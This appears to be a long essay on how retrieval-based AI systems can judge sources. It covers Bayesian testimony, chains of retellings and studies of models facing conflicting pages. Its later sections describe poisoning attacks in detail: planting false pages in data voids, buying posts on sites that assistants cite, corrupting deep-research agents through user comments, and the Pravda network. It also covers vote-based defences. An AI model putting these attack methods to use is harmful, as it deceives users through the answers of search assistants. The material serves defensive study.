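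A retrieval system could copy the rule by asking why each person in the chain should be believed. The rule has a weakness, though, because a court that tests the layers one at a time never adds up the risk. Shao and colleagues' formula for r describes a single retelling, and applying it repeatedly gives the reliability after n retellings:

rₙ = ½ + (r₀ − ½)(1 − 2e)ⁿ

Here r₀ is the reliability of the original statement, and e is the chance that a retelling reverses it. For a statement that is 95% reliable and retellings that go wrong 10% of the time:

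| Retellings | Reliability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 |
| 1 | 86% | 6.1 |
| 2 | 79% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 65% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 55% | 1.2 |

Each retelling seems fairly reliable by itself, but after ten of them the report is almost worthless. The formula assumes that every error turns a yes into a no, whereas real retellings more often lose a qualification, such as which batches a recall covers. When a notice is copied exactly, e is close to zero and the tenth copy is as accurate as the first. A model can go wrong by counting copies as confirmations, or by trusting the last of several loose retellings as if it were the original.

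### Grading everyone in the chain

Muslim scholars developed a method for tracing repeated reports to their origin. A hadith is a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did, and its *isnad* is the list of people who passed it on. After his death in 632, hadiths circulated through longer and longer chains of narrators. Some hadiths contained errors, and some were invented. Scholars compiled biographical records of the narrators and graded each narrator's integrity and precision.

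Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, adapts the method to AI systems that build a store of knowledge from documents. The "narrators" are the original source, the program that extracts its text and each model that summarizes or rewrites it. The system works as follows:

1. It records every step between the source and the stored claim. A chain with a gap can't rank above weak.
2. It grades each narrator as reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected, with a separate grade for each subject. A new version of a model starts without a grade.
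3. It gives the chain the grade of its worst narrator.
4. It can raise the grade if a separate chain supports the claim, provided that the chains share no narrators and that at least one supporting chain meets a minimum standard.
5. It checks the claim against what is already in the store, whatever the chain's grade.

The system then serves the claim, holds it for a human reviewer, or quarantines it. In one example, a claim that a photon's momentum is h/λ conflicts with an earlier entry that gives momentum as mv. The system sends the conflict to a reviewer, who notes that the first formula belongs to quantum physics and the second to classical physics.

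Checking the content separately is sensible, because even reliable narrators can pass on a mistake that was there from the start. Hadith scholars also checked whether apparently separate chains passed through the same narrator, and treated those that did as less independent, centuries before Goldman made the same point about gurus. But grading a chain by its worst narrator ignores its length. If every narrator makes errors 10% of the time, a chain of five gets the same grade as a chain of one. Yet by the formula above, the reliability of a perfectly reliable original would fall to 66% after five retellings and only to 90% after one.

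Raja tested the system on 20,000 statements from physics textbooks, after corrupting some of them. The system quarantined every statement that had passed through a rejected narrator, which shows that it follows its own rule but not that the rule is good. It used audits to work out appropriate grades for three of four narrators. It never graded the fourth, an old text extractor that corrupted 18% of what it handled, the highest rate of all. Raja attributes this to a lack of examples, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the experiment assigned extractors to claims at random in equal proportions.

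In the main comparison, the system served at most 4.8% of the statements because its content checker couldn't reach a verdict on most ordinary prose. None of those it served were corrupted, but the experiment included a simulated reviewer that never made a mistake. The rival method served 20% or more, with errors in about 15% to 16%. Raja rightly calls the comparison inconclusive, since a system can easily avoid errors by answering very little.

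The evidence on corroboration is also limited. The system raised the grade in all 603 pairs of matching sentences it evaluated from Wikipedia, but most pairs matched the English edition with the Simple English edition, whose articles are often simplified from the English ones. It also raised the grade in all 104 pairs from two physics textbooks by different authors, but Raja did not test whether it would refuse to raise the grade there when it should.

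A search assistant would also be unable to record every step a claim went through. Raja's system can do so because its operator runs the programs that perform the steps. For the kettle, an assistant can record that it fetched a news page and summarized it, but not what happened between the manufacturer and the newsroom. It has to rely on the page for that, and anyone who invents a recall can also name a fake agency as its source.

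## Weighing a report against what the model already knows

Even when a model can't trace a claim to its origin, it can estimate how probable the claim was before anyone reported it. Hume's classic rule, from his chapter on miracles, is that a report can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself.

For a yes-or-no question, this agrees exactly with Bayes' rule. Let p be the claim's *prior*, its probability before the report, and let r be the chance that the source is right, whichever way the truth lies. After a report in its favor, the claim is more likely true than false only if

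p × r > (1 − p) × (1 − r)

which simplifies to p > 1 − r, so the prior has to exceed the source's error rate.

Suppose a model gives a claim a prior probability of 5%, and a source that is right nine times in ten reports that the claim is true. The model should then raise its credence to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, so the claim is still probably false. A second report from an equally reliable, independent source raises the credence to 81%. A system therefore shouldn't test each report separately and discard those that don't make the claim probable on their own, because its credence would stay at 5% however many independent reports arrived.

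### Price's reply to Hume

Richard Price, the minister who prepared Bayes's essay for publication, thought Hume's rule would make people reject a great deal of true news. Stigler (2018) concludes in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* that Price studied Bayes's method in order to refute Hume on miracles. In his reply to Hume, reprinted in Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure*, Price imagines a newspaper that is right two times in three about uncommon events, such as a death by lightning or the birth of triplets. If the paper reports nine such events, a follower of Hume will reject all nine reports because each event is much less likely than an error by the newspaper, even though six of the reports are true.

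Price's lottery example shows what went wrong. Suppose there are 10,000 tickets and the same newspaper, which is wrong a third of the time, reports that number 1,500 came first. The prior is 1 in 10,000. But if another number won, the newspaper could have printed any of 9,999 wrong numbers, so the chance that it would print 1,500 is only about 1 in 30,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore almost 20,000, which raises the credence from 1 in 10,000 to 67%. The likelihood ratio depends on the chance of this particular false report, which can be far smaller than the chance of some error.

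Price took the point too far. He claimed that when a witness who is right nine times in ten reports a black ball, the odds are nine to one that the ball was black, even if it came from a heap of 99 white balls and one black. In 1,000 such draws, about ten balls will be black. The witness will correctly call nine of them black, but will also call 99 white balls black, so only 9 of the 108 reports of a black ball, about 8%, will be true. Hume's arithmetic applies here because, with two colors, a mistaken witness can only name the other one.

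The newspaper example also works because Price measured the paper by how often its reports of uncommon events were true, which already accounts for their rarity. If two thirds of a site's past recall announcements were genuine, a system should give a similar new announcement a credence of 67%, without lowering that figure because recalls are rare.

Price accepted that improbability matters when it gives someone a reason to lie. He would believe a report that number 1,500 came first in a lottery but hesitate if the report named number 1, which is just as likely but makes a better story. False reports on the web also concentrate on subjects that attract attention or money. Celebrity deaths are a common hoax, but few people would invent a recall of an obscure kettle unless they wanted something from its owners.

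*A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) supports Price with a model in which the reader learns about events and witnesses together. As reports of ordinary events accumulate, uncommon events and false reports both seem less likely, at about the same rate. A single report can therefore make an uncommon event believable. The model assumes that people are as honest about marvels as about ordinary events, and Price advised caution on exactly that point. Philosophers still argue about Hume's essay. Earman considers it a failure, while Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, describes both its meaning and its merits as highly controversial.

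### Revising trust in the source

A surprising report is also evidence about whoever made it. In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model sources that are better than chance but less than perfect, and whose reports don't influence one another. Their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) adds a reader who doesn't know whether a source is reliable. A reliable source reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random. If t is the reader's trust, meaning the probability that the source is reliable, and a is the chance that an unreliable source would make the report anyway, then

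trust after the report = t × p ÷ [t × p + (1 − t) × a]

With t at 80% and a at 50%, the source is right 90% of the time overall, as in the earlier example.

| Reports of the claim | Credence in the claim | Trust in the first source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 80% |
| One | 32% | 29% |
| Two, from independent sources | 81% | 72% |

The first report makes the claim more believable and the source less so. The second report restores most of the lost trust.

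In the philosopher Erik Olsson's models, a listener also revises trust in a source by how well its report fits what the listener already believes. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of someone who says that the Earth is flat. The listener should consider a flat Earth very slightly more likely and the speaker less reliable. Experiments that Peter Collins, Ulrike Hahn and colleagues published in 2018 suggest that people do revise their trust this way.

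An unlikely message can also raise doubts about who sent it. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) compares a text from a relative asking for money with one from an acquaintance. Suppose both people are nine times as likely to ask if they need the money as if they don't, but the acquaintance is a hundred times less likely to ask in either case. If the relative asks half the time on average and 1% of messages are scams, which always ask for money, a request from the relative has a 2% chance of being a scam, while one from the acquaintance has a 67% chance. The likelihood ratio of 9 applies only if the message is genuine, so a reader also has to consider how often the supposed sender would send such a message.

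Language models make similar adjustments. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes experiments from November 2026 in which every model gave an accurate forecaster less influence on questions about nature when the forecaster credited a spirit instead of a measuring post, even though the record of forecasts was the same. GPT-5 and DeepSeek penalized the spirit more than an appeal to intuition, but Claude Haiku and Qwen penalized the two about equally, so those two models may have been penalizing any method that no one could check.

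### When the reader is the one who is wrong

Joint updating is dangerous for a reader with mistaken beliefs. Suppose the claims with a 5% prior are true. If an accurate site makes two of them, on separate topics, the reader's trust in it falls from 80% to 29% and then 4%. Trust in a site that repeats the reader's mistakes on both topics rises from 80% to 88% and then 94%. If the accurate site then makes a third such claim, the reader's credence in that claim rises only from 5% to 5.4%.

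*Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes how a learner who keeps updating on a restricted set of testimony may end up finding credible only those views of the sources that support the testimony it already accepts. A language model runs this risk whenever the world changes after its training, because the outlets that report the change first will seem the least reliable.

A system can reduce the danger by changing a site's permanent record only when something other than the model's opinion has settled the question. It can still trust the site less for the current answer, as long as it doesn't save that lower trust.

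### What models do when a page contradicts their training

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked eight models questions without any documents, then had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting different answers. On one set of questions, GPT-4 kept its original answer only 9% of the time when given only two contradicting passages. It kept the answer 65% of the time with one passage on each side, and 50% when the contradicting passages outnumbered the supporting ones by two to one. Earlier researchers had found that models kept their answers much more often, but they had made false passages by swapping names, which produced odd claims, such as that London is the US capital and has the Washington Monument.

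Xie and colleagues call the 65% result confirmation bias. I think that term is too harsh for this case, because two equally good reports on opposite sides cancel out, and a reader should then return to the answer that seemed more probable before.

 GPT-4's original answers to these questions were also wrong about half the time, so keeping one wasn't always a success.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often a retrieved page corrects a model's answer and how often it introduces an error. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, found a page with each answer, and altered only the answer. When the model had been right without the page and the page was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the page's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the model had been wrong and the page was right, both used the page's answer 90% of the time.

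The models were less likely to accept larger errors. The maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg on its own. It accepted a page that gave 30 mg and one that gave 45 mg, and rejected one that gave 300 mg. Judging the figures by plausibility was enough to reject 300 mg, but not to tell the correct 30 mg from the modest overdose of 45 mg.

Newer models still readily follow retrieved pages. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (May 2026) put one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before a question about the same fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the models first gave their own answers and were then told that a new source disagreed, the figures fell to 85% and 84%. Models were less likely to switch when the fact was well known. In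 that second test, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the source's answer on 85% of questions about the most obscure facts but 54% of those about the best-known ones.

The 99% figure probably overstates how readily the models accept false claims, because someone who states a fact and immediately asks about it may want the answer from that sentence, as in a reading exercise. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

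Telling a model to answer only from its own knowledge is much less effective when the passage it is given is plausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 this instruction on multiple-choice questions. The model kept its earlier answer 89.2% of the time when an accompanying passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. An implausible passage might attribute the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. The plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a changed answer wasn't always wrong, but it still went against the instruction.

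### True news that looks false

The opposite error is to reject a true page because it doesn't fit the training data. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he showed the model news articles and images from that year, and it insisted they were fabricated. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model had no internet connection at first and accepted the date once it got one.

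Search doesn't always remove a model's suspicion of recent events. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from early 2026, quotes the reasoning of Gemini 3 Pro after it had retrieved true reports about the US government. The model took their 2026 dates as signs of "alternate reality or satire", and in another case decided the results were "almost certainly simulated". It nearly always reached a reasonable answer anyway. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the same model treating a nonfiction newsletter about recent events as fiction while editing it.

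Other false denials probably occur because the model never searches, and weighing retrieved pages better wouldn't prevent those. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, ChatGPT told *Wired* that the capture hadn't happened, and Perplexity suggested that the user had seen misinformation. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered correctly two days later by searching. Its training data could hardly have changed in that time, so it probably hadn't searched the first time. The Decoder's *Chatbots continue to fail as reliable sources, this time it's Meta's turn* reports that Meta's assistant had made similar mistakes about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, which Meta attributed to the limits of its training data.

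A model that retrieves a report of an event it doesn't remember has to decide how much that lack of memory counts against the report. Suppose a report from a good news agency justifies a credence of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If the report dates the event well before the training cutoff, and the model would remember 95% of events that important, the lack of memory has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 to 1, and the credence falls to 49%. If the report dates the event after the cutoff, the model would have no memory of it whether or not it happened, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence should stay at 95%.

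A model's general knowledge is still useful for judging claims about events after its training cutoff. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked a model when each of 20 events had occurred and what it knew about them, then kept the eight it didn't reliably know. Of 240 false claims about those eight, the model labelled 122 as refutable from general knowledge, such as the fact that the World Economic Forum doesn't implant microchips, and 108 as claims it had no basis for judging. These labels are the model's own, but a retrieval system could also prompt a model for them and ignore objections based only on unfamiliarity.

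### Accepting a page only when confidence is low

One proposed rule is that a model should accept a page only when it isn't confident in its own answer. Wu and colleagues tested a version in which the model answers with and without the page, then uses the answer whose words it gives the higher average probability. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.3%. Answers given with a page nearly always had high probabilities, so the researchers then ranked with-page answers and without-page answers separately and compared the ranks instead. This raised accuracy to 75.4%.

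GPT-4o wrongly followed pages less often (10.7%, down from 30.4%), but it wrongly kept its own answer more often (8.5%, up from 2.1%). The test also contained far more false pages than an ordinary search would return, which favors any rule that makes a model less likely to follow pages.

The rule needs *calibrated* confidence, meaning that answers the model gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. GPT-4o's averages were often far from that:

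| Questions about | Confidence without a page | Correct without a page | Correct with an accurate page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 82% | 58% | 86% |
| Places | 88% | 58% | 93% |
| Names | 85% | 45% | 99% |
| News | 47% | 9% | 97% |
| Sports records | 50% | 63% | 92% |
| Years | 77% | 54% | 99% |

Even perfect calibration wouldn't justify a fixed cutoff for confidence. If a model and a page give different answers and their errors are independent and equally spread, the odds in favor of the model's answer are

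c × (1 − r) ÷ [r × (1 − c)]

where c is the model's chance of being right and r is the page's. The model should keep its answer only if c is greater than r. Suppose GPT-4o is 85% confident about a name and the page is right 70% of the time. Taken at face value, the confidence favors the model, but if such answers are right only 45% of the time, the odds are almost 3 to 1 in favor of the page.

A model that knows nothing about a rare kettle should give its own guess little weight, but its ignorance doesn't make a page about the kettle more reliable. A model that accepted pages whenever it was unsure would be easiest to mislead on obscure subjects, where an attacker needs to plant the fewest pages.

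A model's confidence is good enough to use when an operator has measured it on similar questions with known answers and corrected any consistent error. The model also has to state its confidence before reading the page. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a method that asks for the model's own answer with the page already in view, and acknowledges that the result isn't a prior independent of the page. The measurement must also cover questions about the present, because a model can be perfectly calibrated about the world at its training cutoff and still be badly wrong about what has changed since.

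### Facts that expire

For a fact that can change, the model should reduce its confidence according to how long ago its training ended:

confidence now = confidence at the cutoff × (1 − yearly chance of change)^years

Suppose a model's training cutoff was 18 months ago, and it is 98% sure who was a country's finance minister then. If such ministers have a 25% chance of leaving each year, the model should now be about 64% sure that the same person is in office. If a page that is right 90% of the time names someone else, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favor of the page. Without adjusting for the time since the cutoff, the model would put the odds at about 5 to 1 in favor of the old minister. No adjustment is necessary for a person's year of birth, and hardly any for a country's capital.

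Models may do the reverse. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that pages persuaded models least about changing or disputed facts, and that whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than its subject's popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered and that the frequency of edits to a subject's database entry didn't, but the questions in that study were mostly about fixed facts, such as who directed a film. Neither result shows how current models treat a report that a minister has changed.

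A system can help by giving the model today's date and its training cutoff. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* sensibly suggests telling models that recent news will seem as surprising as it would to someone who had spent months out of contact in a cave.

An attacker can exploit the same allowance by making a false claim about events after the cutoff. A false page announcing that the finance minister resigned last week contradicts nothing the model learned in training, and a resignation is plausible. The 90% in the calculation then has to come entirely from evidence about the source, such as whether the announcement appears on the ministry's own domain.

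## Answering when some retrieved pages are hostile

Publishers change their pages once they learn what search engines and language models favor. A rule for judging sources may therefore work well until people who want to deceive the system find out about it.

### What a sign of honesty costs to fake

Suppose 60% of honest product pages contain statistics and only 20% of dishonest ones do. Statistics then have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of honesty, and a system could reasonably give pages that contain them more weight. If dishonest publishers notice and add statistics to 95% of their pages, the ratio falls to 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. Starting from even odds, a system that still uses the old ratio will put the probability that a page with statistics is honest at 75%, when the correct figure is 39%.

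An attacker has a reason to fake a sign if

gain from a successful lie × increase in the chance of success > cost of the sign

Suppose a swindler would gain $2,000 by getting a fake customer support number into an assistant's answers, and adding some sign of credibility to a page raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. The swindler should be willing to pay up to $200 for that sign. Inventing statistics costs nothing, so the swindler will add them to the page if they help at all.

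A high price isn't enough to separate honest publishers from impostors, because it may put off both. In "Job Market Signaling" (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that a qualification can reveal ability if able people can get it more easily than others. Similarly, a verification badge that anyone can buy doesn't distinguish a manufacturer from an impostor, because both pay the same price. It is much easier for the manufacturer to post a notice on its own domain than for an impostor, who would have to break into the site.

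Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested both signs that are easy to fake and signs that are hard to fake. They made up 56 harmless falsehoods, such as the claim that small aircraft at an air show were always red, and published one web page about each. They questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and skeptical tones, collecting 504 answers. The table shows how often an answer cited the planted page, used its content or listed it as a source.

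| Where the page appeared | Pages | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Established site, over six years old | 20 | 56% |
| New site that the researchers submitted to Google | 21 | 29% |
| New site left for search engines to find | 15 | 0% |

Easy improvements to the text made no detectable difference. Forty-six of the pages had technical terms, statistics, citations, an early summary and safety advice, and the other ten had none of these. Ten pages are too few to rule out a small effect, but the results rule out a doubling of the odds. In the same researchers' survey of existing web pages, technical terms and statistics were each associated with roughly double the odds that ChatGPT would retrieve a page, but this may be because good pages tend to have both.

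Planting false claims on established personal sites also seems to work. The journalist's invented story that assistants repeated within a day was a BBC test, and OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews among the tools it fooled. A search specialist who took part describes a second test in Search Engine Journal. The specialist blogged about a Google update that never happened, claiming Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza", and AI Overviews presented the update as fact within 24 hours.

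### Posting on sites that assistants already cite

Attackers can post on many established sites without owning them, because those sites let anyone post. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, recorded 17,211 citations from ten Chinese and English AI search services. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of each service's ten most-cited sites. The researchers also tried to open accounts and post on 22 popular platforms, and met only low or moderate barriers on 15.

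A post on a site that AI services often cite benefits from that site's standing. In five matched comparisons, an article on such a site always appeared in the services' answers before a similar article on a site they seldom cited. The best of the seldom-cited sites needed 20 posts to appear in any answer. Forty posts on a self-hosted site got no citations within a week.

An attacker can pay to have false claims posted on sites that assistants trust. Researchers paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a scientific technique they had made up. Within 28 minutes the firm had placed 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance, cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. One purchase can't show how often such firms succeed, but it suggests that a post on a trusted site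 can cost about a dollar.

Ranking by type of source has the same weakness. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that misleading documents were harder to move down the results when they were falsely labeled as a higher-ranked type of source.

Penalties can discourage spammers from manipulating AI answers, but they have little effect on a spammer who loses only a throwaway account. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google's spam policies covered attempts to manipulate its AI answers by June 2026.

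### How often planted text reaches the answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for this research. The researchers planted five texts for each target question in collections of up to millions of documents, and the systems gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. The systems retrieved five texts per question, so the planted texts could fill all five places. The attack also requires the ability to add documents to the collection, which is hard with a company's private archive and easy with the web.

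Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech studied programs that run many searches and write a long report (*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, 2026). They found that different questions on the same topic often led to the same few discussion threads and videos, so consulting more pages may not make these programs safer. One video came up for all 11 questions that compared products.

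They ran 176 questions through three open-source research programs, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using the small model GPT-4o-mini. For each topic they chose the page of user posts that came up most often and added about 13 words promoting something fictitious, such as a restaurant. Their software made this change in the search results before the program received them, leaving the live web untouched.

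| Program | Search returned the altered page | Report named the fake, all runs | Report named the fake, if the page came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

The widely quoted range of 38–51% comes from the last column. The middle column is a better guide to what users would see, but it is probably still somewhat high because the researchers put the words straight into the short extract that a search engine shows, where a real comment might not appear. When they instead added about 130 words to the end of whole threads, altering three threads per topic, between 18% and 31% of reports named the fake.

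The programs were harder to fool on some topics. When a search returned the altered page, a fake roadside-assistance company got into 45% to 100% of reports, but a fake cryptocurrency got into no more than 30%. After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of medical supplement forums reported that people were already trying such attacks there. In a further simulation with 460 questions about supplements, 10% of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

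Liu and colleagues used the live web, publishing 27 articles on nine sites and questioning the ten search services every day for a week. Eight services, including four that mainly serve English speakers, cited their articles about a made-up concept. The table covers those four from the day each first cited an article.

| Service | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating its invented details |
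|---|---|---|
| Grok | 94% | 53% |
| Google AI | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 35% | 10% |

A model can evidently cite a page without accepting its claims. Perplexity linked to the articles in more than a third of its answers but never repeated the details the researchers were looking for.

The articles about an invented product and those taking a side in an existing debate each reached only three of the ten services. Southern (2026) therefore reported, in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, that the other topics mostly failed. That is correct for the main experiment, but the researchers then tried ten more invented topics, including foods, places and products, with one post on each of three sites. Nine of the ten reached at least three services. Existing discussion probably protected the debate topic, but it can't explain why the invented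 product failed, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

A false page can still affect answers after it is deleted. The researchers deleted all their articles after 11 days, and several services were still citing them over the next four days.

### When little else has been written

A *data void* is a subject for which searches find little or no reliable material. Guerra and colleagues chose falsehoods about such subjects, which helps explain why a single page succeeded so often. False claims attached to a recent event succeeded most often, and leading questions about conspiracies least often. A recent event has few reliable pages about it and may fall after the model's training cutoff.

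Only 27% of the answers that cited or used a planted page included any warning, such as a note that no other source confirmed the story. The share was 41% for skeptical questions and 16% for neutral ones. Changing the question's tone or the model didn't clearly change how often the planted page appeared, so users could do little to protect themselves.

Data voids are also central to a dispute over Russian propaganda. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and they argue that it was trying to influence AI models more than human readers. The Alliance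 for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes about 150 seemingly independent sites that republish Russian state media, officials and sympathetic influencers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got very different results a month later. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% referred to a Pravda site. Fourteen of those 34 references came from five questions that NewsGuard had used, and 20 came from five equally narrow questions that the researchers wrote to match Pravda stories. The other three questions, about widely debunked claims, produced no references to Pravda. The researchers concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda because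 they found little else, and saw little evidence of successful "grooming", meaning deliberate seeding of false text for AI systems to absorb.

They also criticized the audit for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. These are serious objections to the figure of 33%. But the figure of 5% comes from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, and a different 13 could have given a different result.

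The data-void explanation is convincing, but it is a weak argument against manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles will mostly surface where few other people have written, whether or not it planned to. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose, and Ridl, a site about Russian politics, considers the two sets of findings compatible. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids artificially. It is still unproven that Pravda's articles changed what any model learned in training, since a link in an answer shows only that the chatbot retrieved the page.

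For a retrieval system, the publisher's motive matters less than the shortage of honest pages. Blocking the 150 sites would help, but the system can still retrieve the same claims from Wikipedia, which few operators would block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as references.

### Giving each page one vote

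When a model reads ten pages together, nothing limits how much one of them can affect the answer. A page might tell the model that the other nine are forgeries, for instance. *Isolate-then-aggregate* defences set a limit by keeping the pages apart. Xiang, Wu and colleagues introduced this approach as RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). For a question with a short answer, the simplest version works like this:

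1. The system retrieves a fixed number of pages, say ten.
2. It gives the model the question and one page, and records the answer.
3. It does the same with each of the other pages, starting afresh every time.
4. It counts the answers and returns the one with the most votes.

A hostile page now controls only its own vote, whatever it contains. Suppose answer A leads answer B by L votes, and an attacker replaces one page. At worst the page had supported A and its replacement supports B, so A loses a vote, B gains one, and the lead shrinks by two. After m replacements the lead is at least

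L − 2m

so the winner can't change if L is greater than 2m. This holds for every rival answer if L is the lead over the runner-up.

If ten pages favor answer A over answer B by 7 to 3, A leads by 4. Replacing one page leaves A ahead by at least 6 to 4. Replacing two could produce a 5–5 tie, which the guarantee doesn't cover, and replacing three could put B ahead by 6 to 4. Even if all ten pages support A, it is guaranteed to win only when at most four are replaced.

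The argument also works in reverse, which is useful because a live system has only the results retrieved after any attack. If those results split 7 to 3 and at most one page is hostile, replacing that page with the honest one it displaced wouldn't change the winner, so the attack made no difference to the answer. The answer could still be wrong, because honest pages can be wrong too.

Longer answers are harder to count because two pages rarely lead to the same sentence. RobustRAG handles this in two ways. The first extracts keywords from each separate answer, drops those that appear in too few answers, and has the model write a reply from the remaining keywords without showing it the pages. The second builds the reply one word at a time. For each page separately, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the system averages these across pages. With ten pages, replacing one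 page can change a word's average by at most 0.1, and so one word's lead over another by at most 0.2. If "recalled" averages 0.75 and its nearest rival 0.20, two replacements cannot erase the lead of 0.55, but three might. When the lead is too small, the system uses the word the model would have chosen without any pages.

### What the guarantee costs

A large lead is hard to get even when every page is honest. Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question from each of ten honest pages, and each answer has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. The table shows how often the right answer wins by enough to survive a given number of replacements.

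| Replacements to survive | Lead needed | Right answer wins by enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 0 | 85% |
| 1 | More than 2 | 65% |
| 2 | More than 4 | 38% |
| 3 | More than 6 | 15% |
| 4 | More than 8 | 3% |

The system can still answer the remaining questions, but without the guarantee.

Isolation also prevents the model from combining pages. Suppose one page lists the recalled batches of a kettle by factory code, and another explains which codes match which serial numbers. Someone who asks whether their kettle is affected needs both. A model that reads each page separately can only answer "I don't know" each time, so the vote fails even though the two pages together contain the answer. Xiang and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy on unattacked questions in exchange for the guarantee, and that loss should be greatest on questions like this one.

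Shen, Imana and colleagues tried to reduce these drawbacks in *ReliabilityRAG* (2025). Their system first gets a separate answer from each page and has another model check every pair of answers for contradictions. It then looks for the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked pages. Finally, the model reads the chosen pages together, so it can combine their information. Finding the largest group takes too long when there are many pages, so the system instead draws small samples that favor high-ranked pages, answers from each sample, and combines the results. The researchers report that the method resists attacks better than earlier defences, keeps accuracy high on clean pages, and handles long answers much better.

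On the five kettle pages, the method would keep the manufacturer's notice and the three news pages and drop the forum post that calls the recall a hoax. It would do the same if the notice and the news pages were forged, because it selects pages that agree with each other.

Using search rank is sensible to the extent that a high rank is expensive to fake. Guerra and colleagues found a very large difference between established and unknown sites, which supports the idea. The $14 posts are evidence against it, since they show how cheaply someone can use an established site's standing. The guarantee also holds only if the contradiction checker works and the number of hostile pages is limited.

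A method that looks for contradictions can miss a lie that contradicts nothing. If nine pages recommend different restaurants and a tenth recommends one that doesn't exist, the pages don't conflict, so the fake can reach the final answer. RobustRAG's keyword count would probably drop the fake because only one page mentions it, but it would also drop a real restaurant that only one page mentions. Neither method can tell these two cases apart, so the better choice depends on whether a missing recommendation or a false one would do more harm.

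### Filtering pages before and after the answer

Zhang and colleagues tested simpler defences against their comment attack, including blocking eight large sites that carry users' posts, which stops any attack through those sites. Co-STORM, the only program they tried this on, lost about 2 of the 12.5 pages it normally found per question, and an automatic quality score for its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers conclude that blocking degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 is weak evidence. They argue, reasonably, that the score reflects the quality of the writing more than the loss of first-hand experience.

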